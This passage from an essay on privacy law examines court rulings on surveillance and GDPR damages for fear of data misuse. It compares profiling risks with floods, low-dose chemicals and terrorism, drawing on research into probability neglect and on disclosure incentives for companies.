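The American and European judges were both responding to the difficulty of proving secret surveillance. In *Clapper*, Alito wrote that the lack of any evidence of interception "substantially undermines" the plaintiffs' case. But as with apps that secretly share data, a lack of evidence means little when people who are being watched would hardly ever find any.

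Secrecy is a reason to let people sue on less evidence, but it would be a mistake to believe their claims because of it, since secrecy doesn't make surveillance more likely.

At the hearing in *Clapper*, someone suggested that the government could tell the judge in private whether it was listening to the plaintiffs. Alito objected that terrorists could then find out whether they were under surveillance by filing a lawsuit and seeing whether the judge dismissed it. This is a strong objection to having courts check each plaintiff's file, but a much weaker one to the approach in Strasbourg, where judges examine the law without having to determine whether anybody listened to the applicant. A ruling like *Zakharov* would not reveal whether a terrorist was under surveillance, because anyone with a mobile phone could have brought the case.

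TeachPrivacy, a blog on privacy law, proposes something similar for the United States. People could challenge a programme for collecting information on too much lawful speech and association, whether or not it had chilled their own, and the government would have to justify how widely it collected. American courts would have to relax the standing rules to allow this. The drawback is that judges who review a law in the abstract have to imagine how officials use it, so they might strike down powers that officials use carefully or approve ones that they abuse.

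Alito also denied that his ruling put Section 702 beyond review. The special court would examine the government's procedures, phone and internet companies could challenge orders to help, and prosecutors would have to tell defendants if they planned to use evidence from the programme. The last of these hadn't worked in practice, since the Justice Department first gave a defendant such a notice in October 2013, five years after the section became law and several months after the Snowden leaks. In any case, Alito wrote, even if nobody else could sue, that would be no reason to let these plaintiffs do so, whereas a judge at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg would treat it as one of the best reasons.

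### Fear as damage in the European Union

The Court of Justice of the European Union interprets the GDPR. Article 82 of the regulation lets people claim compensation for financial or other damage caused by a breach. They have to show both a breach and some damage, but the damage can be emotional.

In July 2019 hackers broke into Bulgaria's tax agency, and the data of more than six million people ended up online. One of them sued the agency because she feared that someone would misuse her data. In December 2023, in case C-340/21, the EU Court of Justice held that fear of misuse can count as damage even if no misuse has happened. The person has to prove the fear, and the national court has to check that it is well founded in the circumstances. The agency, which has the evidence about its security, has to prove that the security was appropriate.

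Six weeks later the Court set a limit in case C-687/21. A customer at a German electronics shop had bought an appliance on credit. Another customer jumped the queue and left with the appliance and the paperwork, which included the buyer's address, income and bank details. Staff got everything back within half an hour. The Court held that if the other customer never became aware of the data, the buyer couldn't claim compensation for fearing that a copy might exist, because that risk was "purely hypothetical".

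The two cases differ in more than probability. After the Bulgarian hack, strangers certainly had the claimant's data, even if the chance that a criminal would pick her out of six million people might have been small. In the shop, nobody seems to have read the papers. The Court set no minimum chance of misuse, so a fear can presumably be well founded even if misuse is unlikely, much as it is reasonable to worry about a medical test that will probably come back clear.

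Rulings in 2025 confirmed that the damage can be slight. In January the EU's General Court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a man whose internet address had gone to Meta in the United States when he signed in to an EU website through Facebook. The court applied rules for EU institutions that resemble the GDPR, and accepted that his uncertainty about what would happen to his data was damage. In September the Court of Justice ruled on a bank that had sent a job applicant's salary details to the wrong person. It held that fear or annoyance can count as damage if the person shows that they felt it and that the breach caused it.

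This approach is closer to *TransUnion* than it looks, because Kavanaugh left open whether distress about a risk could support a claim for damages and pointed out that the 6,332 class members hadn't shown any such distress. Under either approach, people who never find out about a profile can't claim to have feared it, so an organisation that hides its profiling well enough owes no damages for fear.

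### Two kinds of mistake

The courts ask for very different things:

| Case | What the person wants | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| *Clapper* | An order to stop future surveillance | Interception is "certainly impending", or perhaps a substantial risk |
| *TransUnion* | Damages | Harm that has already happened |
| *Zakharov*, no effective remedy at home | A ruling on the law | The law could apply to them |
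| *Zakharov*, effective remedy at home | A ruling on the law | Their own situation puts them potentially at risk |
| C-340/21 | Compensation | A breach of the GDPR and a well-founded fear |

A court can make two mistakes here. It can hear a claim from someone whom nobody watched, which wastes time, may expose secrets and draws judges into running the security services. Or it can turn away someone who was watched, and leave unlawful surveillance in place. If U is the cost of the first mistake and R the cost of the second, the court should hear the claim when the chance that the person was watched is above

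U ÷ (U + R)

If turning away a real victim is nine times as bad as hearing an unfounded claim, this threshold is 10%, and the lawyers in the opening example are on the borderline. A 95% threshold would imply that hearing an unfounded claim is 19 times as bad as turning away a real victim. No judge has put it this way, but a standard like "certainly impending" makes sense only if hearing an unfounded claim is much worse than turning away a real victim.

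R depends on what happens to a victim whom the court turns away. If another court or an independent regulator will examine the surveillance, turning the victim away does little harm. If nobody will, the surveillance may continue for years and affect far more people than the one who sued. The *Zakharov* test is consistent with this reasoning, since it requires more evidence of risk when people have an effective remedy in their own country.

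Kavanaugh argued that when no private person can sue over a violation, enforcing the law is the executive branch's job. Government enforcement works reasonably well against companies. The Los Angeles city attorney, for example, could sue the owner of the Weather Channel app without showing that it had sold his own location. But it works badly against secret surveillance by the executive branch, which would have to sue its own agencies.

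## How profiling compares with other uncertain risks

Insurers, health regulators and counterterrorism officials also face harm that nobody can prove, as judges do. They have spent decades dealing with losses that are rare, hard to trace or hard to predict, and some of what they have learned applies to profiling.

| | Floods | Low-dose chemicals | Terrorism | Profiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are base rates known? | Mostly | Often not, because small effects don't show up | Poorly, especially for the worst attacks | Fairly well for collection, hardly at all for misuse |
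| Do people learn from outcomes? | Yes, but they forget | Rarely | Yes, and they may overreact | Rarely, except after a hack |
| Can a harm be traced to its cause? | Yes | Seldom for any one person | Usually | Seldom by the victim, sometimes by the company |
| Do losses strike many people at once? | Yes | Many people, but over years | Yes | Sometimes |
| Does an opponent adapt? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
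| Can exposure be undone? | Yes, by moving house | Only future exposure | Partly, by avoiding likely targets | Only partly, because copies remain |

### Flood insurance

Ordinary home insurance in the United States doesn't cover flooding. Homeowners have to buy flood cover separately, nearly always through the National Flood Insurance Program, which the federal government runs. They have much better information than the user of a weather app. Most communities have decades of flood records, and public maps show the areas with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year. Over a 30-year mortgage, that comes to

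1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

In *Measuring flood underinsurance in the USA*, Amornsiripanitch, Biswas and colleagues (2025) estimate the expected flood damage to single-family homes at $24.4 billion a year and find that insurance would leave 70% of it uncovered. Only a third of the nearly six million homes at risk had flood insurance. For 2.2 million homes, full cover cost no more than the average yearly damage, so anyone who dislikes risk should have bought it, but 88% of these homes had too little cover.

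Some of the owners could not have bought more cover from the federal programme, which pays at most $250,000 for a building. Of the underinsured homes, 23% already had that much. Other owners may not have had the money. In the poorest three-tenths of neighbourhoods, the average uninsured loss came to more than 18% of a household's yearly income. Qin and Voorheis (2026) are more optimistic in *Flood Risk, Insurance, and Housing in the United States*. Using records of individual households instead of neighbourhood averages, they found that people in floodplains are increasingly protected, although a group of poor homeowners still has no insurance.

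People may also treat a small risk as no risk. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) describes insurance experiments in which people paid almost nothing to cover risks below some threshold and far more than the expected loss for risks above it. In another study, people heard that the chance of dying in a car accident was 1 in 4 million per trip, and 90% said they wouldn't wear a seat belt. Over 50,000 trips, that risk adds up to about 1 in 80. Small profiling risks from many apps add up in the same way.

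Experiencing a disaster changes how people respond to a risk for a while. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, found that the share of homeowners with flood insurance rose by up to 9% after a large flood and then fell back, with no detectable effect after nine years. The flood hadn't changed the price of insurance, and it added very little to decades of flood records. Insurance purchases also rose in communities that weren't flooded but shared a television market with the flooded area, by about a third as much as in the flooded communities. This increase was just as large when the two communities had very different flood histories. Some residents of flooded communities probably forgot the flood, and newcomers replaced others who moved away. The effect faded faster in growing communities, which suggests that newcomers were part of the reason.

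Rules, beliefs and prices also seem to influence whether people have flood insurance. Inside the official flood zones, where federally regulated mortgages require it, 60% of homes at risk are insured, compared with 22% outside. The requirement probably explains only part of this gap. Gallagher notes that lenders often didn't enforce it, and calculates that 97% of policyholders bought insurance by choice. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues also found less underinsurance in places where more people expected global warming to harm them personally, though this is only a correlation. According to Insurance Business' *Booming private flood insurance hasn't solved America's coverage crisis*, a December 2025 study found that recent price rises had substantially reduced the number of people with federal cover, and that the declines were steep in poorer communities.

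Many homeowners don't protect themselves against floods even when they have a flood map and a price for insurance, so publishing the rate at which companies misuse profiles won't be enough to make app users protect themselves. The timing of a warning may matter more. Gallagher suggests that automatic renewal or multi-year contracts could keep people insured after they buy a policy just after a flood. Similarly, a privacy regulator could get people to switch off location access in the weeks after a big leak, since the setting stays off even after they stop thinking about it.

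Learning from experience works less well for profiling than for floods or hacks. A flood hits a whole town, appears on the news, and has an obvious cause. A hack is similar, but if profiling makes a thousand people each pay slightly too much for insurance, they have no reason to compare what they pay. People who judge the danger by what they hear about will therefore know more about data thieves than about companies that use profiles quietly.

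Insurance against secret profiling would also be hard to sell. An insurer needs some idea of how likely an event is, and both sides must be able to recognise when it has happened. Someone with a high car insurance quote can't show that a profile caused it, whereas a homeowner claiming for water damage can show the insurer a wet carpet.

### Harm without identifiable victims

Low-dose chemicals can do harm that nobody can trace to them. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines three substances, with 1,000 people exposed to each. Every substance adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk of a disease:

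| Substance | Disease | Cases without exposure | Cases with exposure | Chance that the substance caused a given case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A rare liver cancer | About 0 | 5 | About 100% |
| B | Leukaemia | 10 | 15 | 33% |
| C | Lung cancer | 100 | 105 | About 5% |

Each substance makes five extra people ill. Doctors can identify the victims of substance A, because hardly anyone else gets that cancer. With B, Hansson says, researchers could see the increase in the statistics but couldn't tell which five of the 15 patients it had affected. With C, they couldn't even distinguish the increase from chance.

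A group of more than 1,000 people is needed to show the contrast between B and C. An unexposed group of 1,000 would have 15 or more cases of leukaemia about 8% of the time, so the evidence against B would be fairly weak. With 5,000 people, chance alone would produce B's 75 or more cases less than 0.1% of the time, but C's 525 or more about 12% of the time.

According to Lundgren and Stefánsson, Martin Peterson used this example to reject the version of the de minimis principle that ignores undetectable risks. The Health Physics Society, an American organisation of radiation specialists, came close to such a rule in 1996. It said that below certain doses of radiation, experts should describe the risk only in words and stress that they couldn't detect any harm.

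Hansson calls this position untenable, because undetectable effects can be large. As a rule of thumb, studies of human populations reliably detect an effect only if it raises a risk by at least a tenth. If a disease already kills 10% of people, a substance could kill another 1 in 100 without anyone noticing. That is 1,000 times the limit of 1 in 100,000 that people often propose for a deadly risk. A regulator can compensate with a safety factor, for example by allowing only a thousandth of the lowest dose at which harm shows up.

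Someone who stops using a weather app can't take back location data that has already been sold, much as someone who stops drinking contaminated water can't undo their earlier exposure.

### A loan refusal

Suppose two lenders start using a broker's profiles, and at each one the profiles lead to five extra refusals per 1,000 applicants. Lender A used to accept everyone, while lender B used to refuse 100 in 1,000. Anyone lender A now refuses can be sure the profile was responsible. For someone lender B refuses, the chance that the profile was responsible is only 5 in 105, or about 5%.

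If a refusal costs an applicant $2,000, the expected harm from the profiles is $10 per applicant at all three lenders. But if a court awards damages only to people who can show that the profile was more likely than not to blame, Lender A owes $10,000 for every 1,000 applicants, while B and C owe nothing. B and C refuse so many applicants for other reasons that nobody refused there can show that the profile was probably the cause.

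Counting refusals might not reveal the problem even with millions of applicants. If lender C has a fixed amount to lend, the profiles could make it refuse 30 people it would otherwise have accepted and accept 30 it would otherwise have refused. There would still be 100 refusals. An investigator who knew only the refusal rate would conclude that the profiles had made no difference, although 30 people had been denied a loan because of them.

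The cause of a refused loan can be much easier to find than the cause of a cancer, though. Nobody can examine a tumour and find out whether the patient would have had it without substance C. But if software made the loan decisions, lender C could run it again without the profiles and see which answers changed. This wouldn't work if an employee had read the profile and formed an impression, and it would be harder if the lender had bought a finished score from another company. For many automated decisions, however, the lender could find out why someone didn't get a loan, even though the applicant can't.

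Regulators of profiling should therefore accept, as chemical regulators have had to, that a harm can be serious even if nobody can name a victim. But they could help identify victims by requiring lenders to keep enough records to repeat a decision. They may have to require this, because a safety factor is useless without a known harmful dose, and nobody has found the amount of location data at which misuse begins.

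### Terrorism and vivid harms

People who leave their homes uninsured may still worry a lot about terrorism. Mueller and Stewart, in *Terrorism and Bathtubs*, report that Islamist extremists have killed about six people a year in the United States since the attacks of 11 September 2001, far fewer than drown in bathtubs. Some people reply that the number is low because of counterterrorism. The count also excludes the September 11 attacks themselves, which killed nearly 3,000 people in one morning, far more than any bathtub accident could. *Sacrificing Civil Liberties to Reduce Terrorism Risks* points out that there is little statistical basis for estimating such risks, which include tiny chances of extreme catastrophe.

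Still, people's fears don't seem to follow the odds very closely. Sunstein calls this *probability neglect*: when an outcome arouses strong emotions, people concentrate on how bad it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. In one experiment that he describes, people imagined facing either a $20 penalty or a short, painful electric shock, and said how much they would pay to avoid it. These are the median answers:

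| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People offered 18 times as much to avoid a penalty when it was almost certain as when it was unlikely. For a shock, they offered less than one and a half times as much. In another study, people would pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for insurance against every cause, including terrorism.

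Sunstein also asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the risk was ten times as high, the average offer rose by 173% if the question described the cancer plainly and by 81% if it gave gruesome details. This fits the theory, but the difference between the increases wasn't statistically significant.

In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) tried to rule out the possibility that people simply find some harms worse than money can express. They asked 40 students how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects of a medicine, such as insomnia or memory loss. The students then chose between medicines with different chances of side effects, and between gambles in which they could lose the sums they had named. The two sets of choices should have matched, but the students reversed their preference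 46% of the time. They picked the option with the better expected value in 61% of the money gambles and 49% of the medical ones. A later study in the series found that people paid less attention to probabilities when side effects were at stake.

The effect may not be very general. The paper on the shock experiment also reported that people were surprisingly keen on a small chance of a kiss from a film star. When other researchers repeated the kiss experiment with more than 7,000 people, they found a slight difference in the opposite direction.

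*Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that terrorists understand probability neglect and use it to cause fear out of proportion to the expected harm. The wager for mass surveillance also relies on probability neglect, since it focuses attention on the worst attack and not on its likelihood. Data brokers, by contrast, make money when nobody thinks about them, and a file of coordinates frightens hardly anyone. This may be partly why the idea of a listening phone worries people more than location tracking does.

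Campaigners could correct this by describing stalkers and tyrants. Sunstein thinks vivid worst cases draw attention to a neglected danger better than statistics do. But they can frighten people out of harmless searches, and fear is itself a harm. If information doesn't calm an unfounded fear, he would support a cheap measure that does. The microphone indicator on phones may be an example, since it costs users nothing. Such a measure can backfire if people take it as a sign that the danger was real.

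Dismissing every fear of profiling as probability neglect would be a mistake. Mueller and Stewart could count deaths to show that people fear terrorism too much, but nobody can make the same comparison for misused profiles because there is no count of them. Sunstein himself accepts that focusing on the worst case may be sensible when people can't assign probabilities.

### Uncertainty that suits the company

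Nobody could say which year a river will flood or which smoker will get cancer, even if everyone shared what they knew. But a company that builds profiles could often count them, list who bought them and check how many refusals followed. It may also earn more if its customers underestimate those numbers, so it has a reason to hide its profiling, as Target did with its disguised mailings.

Companies have kept people ignorant of other dangers too. Tobacco firms spent decades casting doubt on the evidence about smoking. Outside scientists could still compare smokers with non-smokers, because smokers know they smoke. People seldom know whether a company has profiled them, so researchers can't easily compare people who have been profiled with people who haven't.

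The rules for deciding under ambiguity take the range of probabilities as given. If a company could narrow the range and chooses not to, its silence may be evidence that the risk is high. Suppose three weather companies have misuse rates of 2%, 6% and 10%. If none of them publishes its rate, users can only assume the average, 6%. The best company would gain customers by proving that its rate is 2%. Users would then expect an average of 8% from the other two, so the middle company would want to prove its 6%. Only the worst company would have a reason to stay silent, so users could infer that its rate is 10%.

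People can't infer much from a company's silence unless careful companies can easily offer believable proof of their practices. At present they can't, because so many privacy labels are wrong. Independent audits would change that. A regulator could also assume that a company's rate is at the worst end of the range until the company supplied its own figures. If the range were 2% to 10%, a company with a rate of 3% would have good reason to publish it. This rule is narrower than the strong form of the precautionary principle because it requires only evidence that the company could get fairly easily.

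There is also a moral argument for such a rule. Hansson writes that risks are always "taken, run, or imposed" by someone, and that it matters whether people risk their own lives or other people's to make a fortune. The weather company earns money by selling location data, while its users bear most of the risk. It seems fair for the company to pay to find out how large that risk is.

The main objection is that a regulator who treated all silence as guilt would punish some honest organisations, because companies and governments can have good reasons for secrecy. If a bank announced that it checks every transfer above $900, thieves would keep their transfers below that amount. A company that described exactly where it keeps its data would help hackers, and one that published its software would help competitors who had paid nothing to develop it. A log of every use of a person's data is itself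 a sensitive file that someone could steal. Some app developers are also silent because they don't know what the advertising code in their own product does.

Most of these reasons justify hiding methods or individual files, but not totals. The bank can keep its rules secret and still publish how many honest customers it blocks by mistake, and an auditor can inspect the rules in confidence. Totals are more sensitive for an intelligence agency. If it reported that it had intercepted no messages from a particular app last year, terrorists would know to use that app. The agency has a better case for reporting only to judges or an independent inspector, but a weather company can hardly claim that publishing the number of its buyers would endanger anyone.
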